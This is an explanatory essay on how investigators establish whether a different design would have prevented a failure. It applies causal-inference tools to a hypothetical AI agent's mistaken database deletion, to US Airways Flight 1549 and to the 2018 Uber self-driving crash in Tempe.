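# Establishing counterfactual causation when investigating AI system failures

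## What it means to say a different design would have prevented a failure

A counterfactual claim is a statement about how a past event would have gone if one thing had been different. Accident investigators routinely make such claims, such as that a bridge would have stood if its bolts had been thicker. Courts need them to assign liability, and engineers need them to decide what to repair. When an AI system fails, the claim is usually about its design, for example that the failure would not have happened with different instructions, different training or another safety check.

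A claim that a different design would have prevented a failure describes an event nobody can observe, because the system ran with the design that failed. Investigators have to infer what would have happened from a reconstruction, a simulation, a second run of the system, or statistics on many similar runs, all of which rest on assumptions. AI makes this harder. Many current systems contain a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, so an engineer cannot work out what it would have done by reading the code. Many learned models also behave partly at random and can give different outputs for the same input.

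The concepts used to judge whether a different design would have prevented a failure predate AI and come from philosophy, statistics and law. The standard examples in those fields involve drugs, firing squads and house fires.

### One failed run, three claims

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, to free disk space by deleting an old test database. The agent deletes the customer database instead. An engineer reads the transcript, the record of what the agent read, reasoned, did and got back during the run. She notices that the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits, let the agent delete a database without asking a person first. Would a confirmation step have prevented the loss?

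She might begin with the company's logs and find that wrong deletions cluster in runs without a confirmation step. That is an association, and the missing step may not be the cause. Perhaps the teams that skip confirmation also give their agents the messiest jobs. So she takes several hundred similar jobs, switches the step on for a random half of them and counts the failures. This is an intervention, because she changed one thing on purpose while holding the rest fixed. If failures drop, she knows that the step lowers the failure rate. But the customers want to know whether their own data would still exist if the step had been on. The lower rate does not settle that counterfactual claim, because the step could stop most wrong deletions and still have let this one through.

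Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) ranks association, intervention and counterfactuals as levels of a hierarchy, from lowest to highest. Results from a lower level are not in general enough to answer questions at a higher one. Pearl's reason is that a controlled trial cannot show how the same patients who took a drug would have done without it. An engineer can restart a copy of a software agent from a saved state, but unless she also controls its random choices, the copy will make new ones. The second run is then more like observing a very similar patient without the drug than observing the same patient.

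American courts already distinguish the two upper levels. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a 2014 suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it caused theirs (specific causation). The court found no general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, left the question open for 80, and found that the plaintiffs could not establish specific causation in the two cases selected for close study. Dawid and Musio note that specific causation is odd because everyone knows the woman took the drug and developed diabetes, and only the relationship between the two events is uncertain. The engineer with the transcript also knows both events, and a more complete transcript would not by itself establish the relationship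 between them.

### The but-for test

Lawyers usually assess specific causation with the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. According to *Causation in the law*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most widely used criterion of causal contribution. In tort law, according to Pearl's *Sufficient Causes* (2019), a defendant owes damages if, more probably than not, the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's action.

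The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a "would have" statement is true if the stated result occurs in the closest possible worlds, which are those that contain the change and otherwise resemble the actual world as much as possible. On this account, the confirmation step would have prevented the deletion if the customer database survives in the worlds most like ours in which the step was on.

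This picture is helpful, but it does not take an investigator very far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple analysis of this type. One problem is that "closest" is vague. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) adds that the alternative is often vague too. If Ann had not taken two aspirins for her headache, she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head, and each of these gives a different comparison. "A confirmation step" is similarly vague. It could be a yes/no box, a box in which a person must type the name of the database, or a second engineer's signature, and the question of whether it would have prevented the failure has no answer until someone specifies which.

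A worse difficulty is overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to produce the harm, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of a firing squad. Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment as Cynthia's passes through his brain. If either woman had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed him. Under the but-for test, neither woman caused his death, which is absurd.

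Suppose an agent's instructions told it to delete anything untouched for thirty days, which included the customer database, and a configuration file also mislabelled that database "test". Either fault alone would have caused the deletion. If an engineer corrects only the label and re-runs the job, the agent deletes the database again, and she may conclude that the label was harmless. If she corrects only the instructions, the agent still deletes it, and she may conclude that the instructions were harmless too.

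Theorists have repairs for this. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, explains that formal causal models also check whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause in other situations that could have arisen, such as one in which Cynthia's rifle jams. But Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy that rescues counterfactual accounts from overdetermination gives wrong answers in other standard puzzle cases. Overdetermination is less of a problem for questions about design than for questions about blame. It is true, and useful to know, that correcting the label alone would not have saved the database, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the label needs no correcting. An engineer can guard against this mistake by testing the two corrections together.

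The but-for test can also pick out too many causes. A house fire started by a match needs oxygen as well, and removing either would have prevented it. Dawid and his co-authors give the related example of Ted, a smoker who lives beside a busy road and develops lung cancer. His smoking and the polluted air may both pass the but-for test, and the probabilities that each caused the cancer can add up to more than one. An investigator who shows that a different design would have prevented a failure has found one cause, but several other changes might also have prevented it.

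### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: infer the circumstances from the evidence (abduction), make the change (action), and predict the outcome (prediction).

Suppose the engineer knows from past records that the agent mixes up two databases in 10% of jobs, and that under the old design every mix-up ends in a wrong deletion. She also knows that when a person has to confirm deletions, they catch 80% of the wrong requests and approve the rest without reading them.

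She first updates her probabilities using the evidence. The customer database is gone, so the agent did mix up the databases in this run, and the probability of a mix-up goes from 10% to 100%. She has learned nothing about the reviewer, because nobody asked a reviewer to approve the deletion, so the chance of a careless approval stays at 20%. Next she supposes that the confirmation step was on and keeps everything else the same, including the mix-up. She then predicts that the deletion would go through only if the reviewer approved it without reading, so there is an 80% chance that the step would have prevented this loss.

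Someone who skipped the first step would conclude that the job had a 98% chance of going well under the new design, because a wrong deletion needs both a mix-up and a careless reviewer, which occur together in 2% of jobs. That figure is correct for the next job but wrong for the failed one, in which the mix-up had already happened. Evidence about the reviewer can change the answer even more. If the office records show that the reviewer on duty approved forty requests that afternoon in about a second each, a careless approval becomes almost certain, and the confirmation step would probably not have prevented the deletion, even though its average performance is unchanged.

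Pearl has a more extreme version. One fair coin decides whether a room contains oxygen, and another decides whether someone strikes a match. In an experiment, striking a match starts a fire half the time. If a room has no fire, it can't have had both oxygen and a match. Only one of the three remaining combinations, which are equally likely, includes oxygen, so a match would have started a fire with probability one third. If the two coins always land alike, striking a match in an experiment still starts a fire half the time, but a room without a fire never has oxygen, so the probability that a match would have started one there is zero.

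Some AI tools for counterfactuals omit the first step. A driving world model is a learned model that generates video of how a traffic scene continues. Developers have presented such models as able to show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the usual procedure gives the model the new action and the footage up to the decision, but not the footage of what happened next. In one of their cases, a red car came out of a side street in the recorded drive. When the model was asked to show what the camera would have seen if the driver had accelerated, it produced a plausible video in which the red car did not come out as it had in the recording.

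Recordings of real traffic don't show what would have happened if a car had acted differently, so Zhang and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA, where they could run the same world twice with different actions. Both world models they tested failed to match the simulator's result for the alternative action. The researchers then projected the recorded footage into the new camera position and used the model to fill in only what the camera had not seen. This restored much of what had been missing, without retraining.

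### Probability of necessity

The 80% in the database example is a probability of necessity, which is the probability that a failure that happened under the old design would not have happened under the new one. The engineer could calculate a single number because she had a complete account of how the failure happens. Investigators of learned models rarely have such an account, but they can often estimate the failure rates under the old design (p) and the new design (q) from an experiment that assigns the designs at random.

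Those two rates do not fix the probability of necessity, but they do confine it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, looked for the smallest and largest values that are compatible with the measured rates. With PN for the probability of necessity, the result is

max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

and nobody can narrow this range without assuming more or measuring something else.

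We can derive the formula by counting runs. Suppose the old design fails in 30% of runs and the new one in 6%. Consider 100 runs, and assume that each has a definite outcome under both designs, although we can observe only one. Let x be the number of these runs that fail under the old design but would succeed under the new one.

| | New design fails | New design succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
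| Old design fails | 30 − x | x | 30 |
| Old design succeeds | x − 24 | 94 − x | 70 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The experiment gives the totals but not x. No cell can be negative, so x lies between 24 and 30. The new design would have prevented at least 24 of the 30 failures, or 80%, and possibly all of them. Even 80% is enough for a court that requires "more probable than not".

If a weaker fix lowers the failure rate from 30% to 25%, the same reasoning gives between 5 and 30 rescued runs out of 30, or 17% to 100%. The upper limit is easy to overlook. The new design could prevent all 30 of the old failures and cause 25 new ones in runs that used to succeed. The upper limit drops below 100% only when the two failure rates add up to more than 100%. For example, a fall from 90% to 60% gives a range of 33% to 44%.

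Courts have often found causation when exposure more than doubles the risk. The formula supports this shortcut, because the lower limit is above one half when p is more than twice q. But Dawid and Musio stress that a smaller increase in risk does not show that causation is improbable.

An analyst can get a single number by assuming what epidemiologists call "no prevention", which here means that the old design never averts a failure that the new one would have suffered. The probability of necessity is then exactly (p − q)/p, its lower limit. Dawid and his co-authors consider this a strong assumption, perhaps too strong, and no experiment can confirm it because it concerns the same run's outcome under both designs. How believable it is depends on the design change. It is believable for a filter that only blocks deletions, since such a filter is very unlikely to cause one. There is little reason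 to believe it when the change is a rewording of a language model's instructions, because that might alter the model's behaviour anywhere.

More information about the failed case is usually a better way to narrow the range. Dawid and his co-authors give an example in which 36% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients recover, so the probability that the treatment cured a particular patient is between 50% and 100%. They then divide the patients into two types of equal size. For the first type, the recovery rates are 60% with treatment and 12% without, which narrows the range to 80% to 100%. For the second, the rates are 12% and 24%, and the range is 0% to 100%. Combined test results for a new agent design can hide a similar difference between easy and hard jobs, so it matters which kind of job the failed run was. Data on an intermediate stage between cause and effect can also help.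 In another of their examples, such data reduce the upper limit from 100% to 76% and leave the lower limit at 60%.

Records of ordinary use sometimes provide information that an experiment cannot. In the aspirin trial that Dawid and his co-authors imagine, 30% of people with headaches recover with aspirin and 12% recover without it. Suppose that outside the trial, where people choose whether to take aspirin, 12% of all people with headaches take none and recover. This group already includes everyone who would recover without aspirin, so nobody who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered anyway, and the probability of causation is 100%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) starts from Tian and Pearl's limits and tightens them using incomplete knowledge of the causal structure.

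All of this assumes that the failed run resembles the runs in the experiment, an assumption Dawid and Musio call exchangeability. This assumption is doubtful for AI failures that began with an unusual input, because a test suite of ordinary jobs may contain no similar input.

### When the outcome is partly luck

Suppose the old and new designs each fail in exactly half of all runs, and chance alone determines which runs fail. The formula then gives a range from 0 to 1, which rules out no possible value.

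Luck in a run can be modeled as a fair coin toss. If one toss decides the outcome for both designs and heads makes either fail, the new design would also have failed in this run, so the probability of necessity is 0. If each design has its own toss, the probability is one half. If they share a toss but the old design fails on heads and the new one on tails, the new design would certainly have succeeded, so the probability is 1. In all three cases each design fails half the time, so counting failures over any number of runs cannot distinguish them. That would require observing both designs in the same run with the same luck, which is impossible because each run uses only one design.

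Sometimes people do know whether chance would have turned out the same way under a different choice. Pearl describes a game in which a player wins a dollar for guessing the toss of a fair coin. Heads and tails each win half the time, so an experiment would find no difference between the two guesses. Yet a player who has just won can safely say that the other guess would have lost, because the guess has no influence on the coin. With a learned model, there is often no comparable fact. *What is a Counterfactual*, an online introduction, traces the difficulty to whether the imagined world gets "the same" die roll as the real one. Dawid and Musio describe one kind of model that carries all the background conditions over to the imagined world and another that lets chance operate afresh there, and they call the choice of what to carry over "a matter of imagination rather than science". The textbook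 *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likewise warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on how the model treats noise. On Lewis's theory, the claims that the new design would have failed and that it would have succeeded may even both be false, since worlds where it fails and worlds where it succeeds are equally close to the real one.

Language models write by drawing each next piece of text at random from a weighted list of options. An engineer can record the random numbers and reuse them with the changed design, but there are several ways to match the old draws to the new options, and they can give different answers about whether the change would have prevented the failure.

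One natural convention is to hold everything fixed until the actual and imagined histories diverge, and let chance events vary after that. Gerstenberg, a psychologist, models human judgment this way. People watch ball A strike ball B, which then rolls through a gate, and say whether A caused B to go through. His model removes A and adds random disturbances to B's path only from the moment the two histories diverge. In his example, B misses the gate in three simulations out of four, so the model is 75% certain that A was the cause. Across 18 animations, people's causal judgments had a correlation of 0.96 with other people's judgments of what would have happened. This is good evidence about how people think, but it doesn't make the convention correct for a court or a safety team.

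The convention can also mislead anyone who re-runs a failed agent. If the runs differ only by luck and each re-run draws its luck afresh, the probability of necessity is the new design's success rate. With the fix that lowers failures from 30% to 25%, a re-run succeeds 75% of the time. Reporting a 75% chance that the fix would have prevented the failure would be misleading, because a re-run without the fix succeeds 70% of the time. A single successful re-run is therefore very weak evidence for a repair, and even a hundred mean little unless someone also re-ran the original design.

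### Letting the surroundings respond

A changed system acts differently, and its surroundings may then act differently too. Investigators test the changed system either with an open-loop replay, which feeds it the recorded inputs regardless of what it does, or with a closed-loop simulation, which re-runs the event in surroundings that respond to its actions.

For a car, an open-loop replay means playing the recorded sensor data to new software and noting when it would have braked. The recording continues as if the car had never slowed down, so after the braking command it no longer shows what would have happened with the new software. Zhang and colleagues use a milder form, in which the camera follows the car's new path while the other road users behave as they originally did. They defend it only for about the first second after the change, arguing that human drivers need about that long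 to notice something and react.

Agents run into this limit sooner. Once the changed agent gives a command that the original never gave, the recording contains no reply to it. The engineer with the lost database can use an open-loop replay to check whether a new version of the agent would have asked for confirmation at the step where the database was lost. What would have happened next depends on the reviewer. To find out, she needs a closed loop, with a copy of the company's computers on which commands really run and a person or program to play the reviewer. Her result then depends on how closely this stand-in matches the real reviewer. If the stand-in reads every request and the real reviewer read none, the simulation will show the confirmation step saving the database when it would not have done so in reality.

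### How deep the change goes

"A different design" can mean a change at any of four levels, and how well investigators can test the change depends a good deal on the level.

The shallowest design change is to the instructions, the text that the model reads before it starts work. An engineer can change one sentence, leave everything else alone and run the job again within minutes. Even a small edit can have wide effects, since a learned model may respond to new wording in places that have nothing to do with the failure. A deeper change is to the rest of the harness, such as which tools the agent has, what its password gives it access to, or how many steps it may take. Here engineers often use an ablation, in which they remove one component and re-run the job to see whether the behaviour disappears. If two components were each enough to produce the failure, it will still occur when either one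 is removed, so ablating them one at a time will wrongly suggest that neither was a cause. The but-for test has the same problem with a firing squad of two, where either shot alone would have killed the victim.

Safeguards are checks outside the model that block or flag its actions, such as the confirmation step or a filter on dangerous commands. They allow some of the firmest claims about prevention. If a fixed rule would have blocked the exact command in the transcript, that command would not have run, and investigators can say so without knowing how much chance affected the model's output. This claim covers only that command, because the agent may then have tried another way to finish the task. Determining whether the database would have survived the next attempt again requires a closed-loop simulation.

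Training is the deepest level and the hardest to test. Different training data or rewards produce a different model, whose output may differ from the original's from the first word, so little of the failed run carries over to the comparison. Retraining a large model is also expensive, and because training is partly random, the same recipe can produce two models that behave differently. An investigator who blames the training can sometimes show that models trained another way fail less often. But for the one run that failed, p and q only set limits on the probability that different training would have prevented the failure, and those limits are often wide.

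## US Airways Flight 1549: simulating what the crew could have done

On 15 January 2009, about two minutes after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries. Could the crew have made it back to a runway instead?

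The plane carried no learned model, but aircraft investigators have decades of practice working out what would have happened if a crew had made other choices, and in this case they had excellent evidence. They also had to account for pilots, who, like a learned model, can act differently from the same starting point.

### From the flight recorder to the simulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, first had to establish the plane's state when the geese hit it. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the flight data recorder recorded 178 kinds of measurement throughout the flight. Investigators combined these with the cockpit voice recording, radar, weather data and a surveillance video of the landing. The birds struck the plane 2,818 feet above the ground, about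 4.5 miles from the nearer end of LaGuardia's runway 22 and 9.5 miles from Teterboro airport in New Jersey.

When the investigators took the engines apart, they found that each had swallowed at least two geese weighing about eight pounds apiece. In each engine, one goose had entered the core, where the fuel burns, and wrecked it. The pilots could not have restored thrust after that, so the investigators could hold the engine damage fixed while they varied the crew's actions. Establishing the damage from the evidence was the abduction step in Pearl's terms.

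In April 2009 a group from the NTSB, Airbus, US Airways, the pilots' union and the French accident investigation bureau met at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. They programmed the simulators with the plane's weight and the wind and temperature on the day of the accident. They reproduced the flight up to the loss of thrust, then gave pilots the controls. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning that the simulated plane responded to whatever the pilot did.

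Pilots made 20 attempts to glide to a runway from a point just before the bird strike. The group discarded five because of poor data or simulator malfunctions, which left these:

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

In all of these attempts the pilot turned towards the airport immediately. The group had fully briefed the pilots, so they knew that both engines were about to fail and how they would respond. One further attempt, to runway 13, failed. In that run the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise how much thrust it has lost and choose what to do.

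### What the delay decides

The NTSB concluded that landing on the river offered the best chance of survival. Some news coverage in May 2010 began with the simulator runs in which the plane made it back. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that tests showed Sullenberger could have returned safely. CBS News reported that the plane would have barely made it if he had turned at once. Airbus called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" but supported the pilots' decision.

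These statements are compatible because one is about what would have happened if the crew had turned at once, and the other is about a turn made after they understood their situation. The crew did not yet have the knowledge they would have needed to decide on an immediate turn. On the real flight, the captain took the controls 12 seconds after the strike and radioed 10 seconds later that they were turning back towards LaGuardia. About a minute after the strike, he declined runway 13. Meanwhile, the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that could not be restarted. US Airways had trained its pilots for a double engine failure at 25,000 feet, and in the training at least one engine always restarted.

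The 35-second delay corrects for hindsight, and the answer depends on how large that correction should be. The evidence on this point is weaker than the Board's firm conclusion suggests. Only one run included the delay. It failed, but so did two of the seven attempts at the same runway without a delay, so one failure would not have been surprising even if waiting had made no difference. Five successes in seven attempts are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 29% to 96%.

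A long enough delay must put every runway out of reach, and physics is better evidence of this than the single delayed run. A plane without thrust can keep flying only by losing height or speed, and the real one dropped from about 3,060 feet to about 1,650 in forty seconds, according to its recorder. But the tests do not show how long a delay is too long. Nobody flew a run with a delay of 22 seconds, the time the real captain took to announce that he was turning back. A dozen runs at each of several delays would have given a curve of success rate against delay, which people could have used even if they disagreed about how fast a crew can reasonably decide.

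The Board's conclusion rests on more than the delayed run. Seven of the 15 attempts failed even with an immediate turn, and a direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan. The captain told investigators that a turn to LaGuardia would have been irrevocable. Even a pilot who knew the simulator results might therefore have chosen the river.

The same sessions also helped settle whether the captain had flown the water landing badly. The plane came down at an angle of 3.4 degrees, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage. The structural standard for ditching was based on an angle of about half a degree. Pilots in Toulouse tried to match that angle. Of their 12 usable attempts, 11 came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The exception was by an Airbus test pilot who levelled off a few feet above the water at high speed and waited for the plane to settle. The NTSB listed the captain's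 difficulty in holding his intended airspeed as a contributor to the damage, and attributed that difficulty to the demands of the emergency. It also listed the regulator's approval of the ditching certification without finding out whether pilots could meet its conditions without engine power. Testing how other pilots handled the same landing moved much of the attention from the captain to the design standard.

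### Why-because analysis

A simulator tests one change at a time, but an accident report contains hundreds of facts, and investigators need a way to decide which were causes. One method is why-because analysis, which Ladkin (2012) describes in *Root Cause Analysis*. The analyst lists the relevant facts, identifies the accident among them, and works backwards from it. She applies the but-for test, using Lewis's closest worlds, to every pair of facts instead of once to the whole accident, and draws an arrow from fact A to fact B if B depended on A.

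Ladkin's graphs of airline accidents typically have between 30 and 120 boxes. A very small one for Flight 1549 might look like this:

```
Goose in left core  --> Left thrust lost  --+

+--> Plane must land ----+
Goose in right core --> Right thrust lost --+                        |

+--> Ditching
Low altitude, 4.5 miles from runway --------+                        |

+--> No runway in reach -+
Time needed to recognise and decide - - - - +
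```

Both engine failures pass the counterfactual test, because an A320 can fly on one engine. The second goose in each engine damaged some fan blades but did not enter the core. The engine would have failed without it, so it has no box in the diagram. The right engine had a compressor stall, a disruption of its airflow, not long before the accident. The stall was not a cause, though it looks suspicious in hindsight. Mechanics had fixed the problem, and the geese would have destroyed the engine even if it had never stalled.

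A second check, the Causal Completeness Test, determines whether the listed causes were enough to bring about their effect. Formally, if the effect had not happened, at least one of its causes must have been missing. The small graph fails this test because a plane with no thrust and no runway in reach could have come down on a city street. The analyst therefore has to add the captain's choice of the river as another cause of the ditching.

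The dashed arrow is difficult to justify because the method requires a yes or no answer, and only five of the seven simulated attempts at the best runway succeeded. Ladkin lets analysts include assumptions if they label them clearly, so this arrow should be labelled as an assumption.

The method is valuable mainly because it makes analysts check links they could skip in a narrative. In a book chapter, *Unfall-Analyse*, Ladkin applies it to a Lufthansa A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993, hit an earth bank and burned, killing two people. The official statement of probable cause covered the crew's decisions, the weather and the design of the brakes. Ladkin and his colleague Michael Höhl took the facts from the body of the same report and tested them in pairs. Their graph narrowed to a single box, the collision with the bank. One arrow into it came from the overrun and the other from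 the presence of the bank, which the airport authority had built for radio equipment. The official statement had left the bank out, although planes will inevitably overrun runways occasionally and it is easy to avoid building obstacles in their path.

Advocates of the method claim that different groups will reach roughly the same conclusions. *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (Ladkin, 2005) limits this claim to groups that agree on the list of facts, which is a demanding condition. If nobody lists the earth bank, the graph will leave it out. Like the but-for test, the method also has trouble with overdetermination.

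### The objection from hindsight

Some safety researchers think investigators should be much more suspicious of "would have" statements. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that counterfactuals add to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to see the outcome as more predictable than it was. An investigator works backwards from the crash and finds one point after another at which the crew could have avoided it. This reduces a messy history to a series of choices that the crew got wrong. The crew may not have seen any choice at those points and may simply have been continuing what they were already doing.

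Dekker gives the example of a plane that crashed in wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The NTSB found that the plane could have flown through it if the crew had held the nose at 15 degrees, set the thrust to a particular value and raised the landing gear on schedule. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why competent pilots did something else, which Dekker considers the hard part of an investigation.

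This view is common in resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how people keep complex systems working. In a talk transcribed by Adaptive Capacity Labs, Johan Bergström of Lund University calls counterfactual reasoning a trap because it analyses an imagined system instead of the one that crashed. Software engineers have adopted the objection too. *The problem with counterfactuals*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, says such reasoning is useful only to people with a time machine. For example, saying that an engineer should have paid attention to an email alert can hide the fact that 90% of those alerts require no action, so the team has learned to ignore them.

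Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim asked people to propose remedies for accidents. Many of those who had first come up with an "if only" thought chose remedies aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. People tend to pick a human action for their "if only", and then propose a remedy that targets that action.

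### What survives it

The usual reply to critics of counterfactuals is that recommending a safety measure requires some claim about what it would prevent. A US Air Force manual quoted in *Unfall-Analyse* defines a cause as a deficiency whose correction "would likely have prevented or mitigated" the damage. The critics' preferred alternative also contains counterfactuals. For example, Bergström says the pilots in one crash did not intervene because the plane seemed to be behaving as they expected. If they would not have intervened even when the plane was clearly behaving unexpectedly, his explanation is wrong.

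This reply works against the time-machine version of the objection, but less well against Dekker, who grants that counterfactuals may help in finding countermeasures and objects only to using them as explanations. The reply also has a gap, because a recommendation is about future flights, and a measure can be worth having even if it would not have helped this one. Strictly, a recommendation implies a claim about the effect of an intervention, not about the past event. The past event is still a useful test case, since a remedy that could not have helped even in the accident that inspired it needs other evidence in its favour.

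The NTSB based some of its recommendations after Flight 1549 on counterfactual claims that the simulator runs had not tested. The crew completed about a third of a three-page checklist that Airbus had designed for engine failures above 20,000 feet. The Board found that they would have been "more likely" to finish a low-altitude checklist, and recommended that manufacturers write one. It also found that the crew would not have wasted time trying to relight the engines if the engine computers had been able to tell them that thrust could not be restored. Both claims are plausible, and neither implies that the plane would have reached a runway. But the simulator runs used the existing checklist and included no such warning, so these findings rest on judgment, unlike those about the ditching angles.

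*A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety* (Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth, 2022) accepts much of the criticism. It agrees that but-for statements tempt investigators to reduce complicated events to chains and to treat any departure from procedure as the explanation. It attributes this to the statements' yes-or-no form, and proposes calculating the probability of a different outcome from a causal model of the system, updated with evidence from the accident. For Flight 1549, this would mean replacing "the crew could have made it back" with a chance of success for each length of delay. This is an improvement, but the model can still leave out the earth bank.

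The most defensible counterfactual claims specify a change to equipment, procedures or surroundings, and assume the people involved knew only what they could have known at the time. Claims that compare a person's performance with that of others in the same position can also be defensible, as in the ditching tests. "The pilot should have turned at once" is not defensible, because it relies on knowledge gained afterwards and doesn't explain why he didn't.

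An engineer repairing an AI agent can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the engineer with the lost customer database adds an instruction never to delete that database, re-runs the job, and sees the database survive. She has warned the agent about the specific failure, much as the group in Toulouse briefed its pilots. An instruction to ask before deleting any database would be a fairer test, because she could have written it before she knew which one the agent would delete. Unlike the investigators in Toulouse, who could not make a briefed pilot forget that the geese were coming, she can restore a copy of the agent to a point before the failure, with no record of what happened next.

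## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: reconstructing the decisions of a self-driving car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

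After Flight 1549, investigators could put other pilots in a simulator. In Tempe, software had made most of the decisions, so investigators needed to know what different software or a different safeguard would have done.

### What the car recorded

Uber gave investigators the car's data. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its label and its earlier positions.

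| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
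| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software predicted that she would continue along the left lane, although she was walking across it. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

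With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to let the software check the hazard or the driver take over. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision by decelerating at no more than 7 metres per second squared. This was not possible, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gently. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

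Removing the one-second delay alone would only have sounded the alert a second earlier, because Uber's software had a rule against braking hard for a crash it could not avoid. If Uber had removed that rule too, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the estimated impact speed falls to a little over 20 mph. An investigator who tested these changes one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered much.

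The brakes could slow the car harder than the software allowed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 73 feet left, and stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. The police found that the car could average about 9 on that road, but brakes take a moment to act, so it would have been very close.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her last look down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no activity at that time.

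### Volvo's emergency brake

The XC90 comes with a collision warning and an automatic emergency brake, both of which were off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated what they would have done in 20 variants of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the car's video. In the simulations, the emergency brake came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car missed her in 17 variants and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

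Running 20 variants is much better than running one, but 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% chance that the brake would have saved her. Volvo chose the variants to cover a range of possible movements, and nobody knows how likely each was.

The simulation also relied on two favourable assumptions. First, Volvo assumed that Herzberg kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successful variants, the slower car took longer to arrive, which gave her time to walk out of its path. In the video, she looks towards the car about a second before the impact. If the braking had made her stop in front of it, some of the 17 misses might have been hits. Second, Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Its simulated system classified her as on a collision course as soon as she was fully in view, 50 metres away, which excludes the kind of error that Uber's software made.

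Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The NTSB gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, but the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the brake would have come on. The system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, but slowing from over 43 mph to under 10 mph requires a reduction of more than 33 mph.

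Physical tests supply some of the missing evidence. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a test track. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. These tests used real sensors, but with dummies and in more controlled conditions than a street at night.

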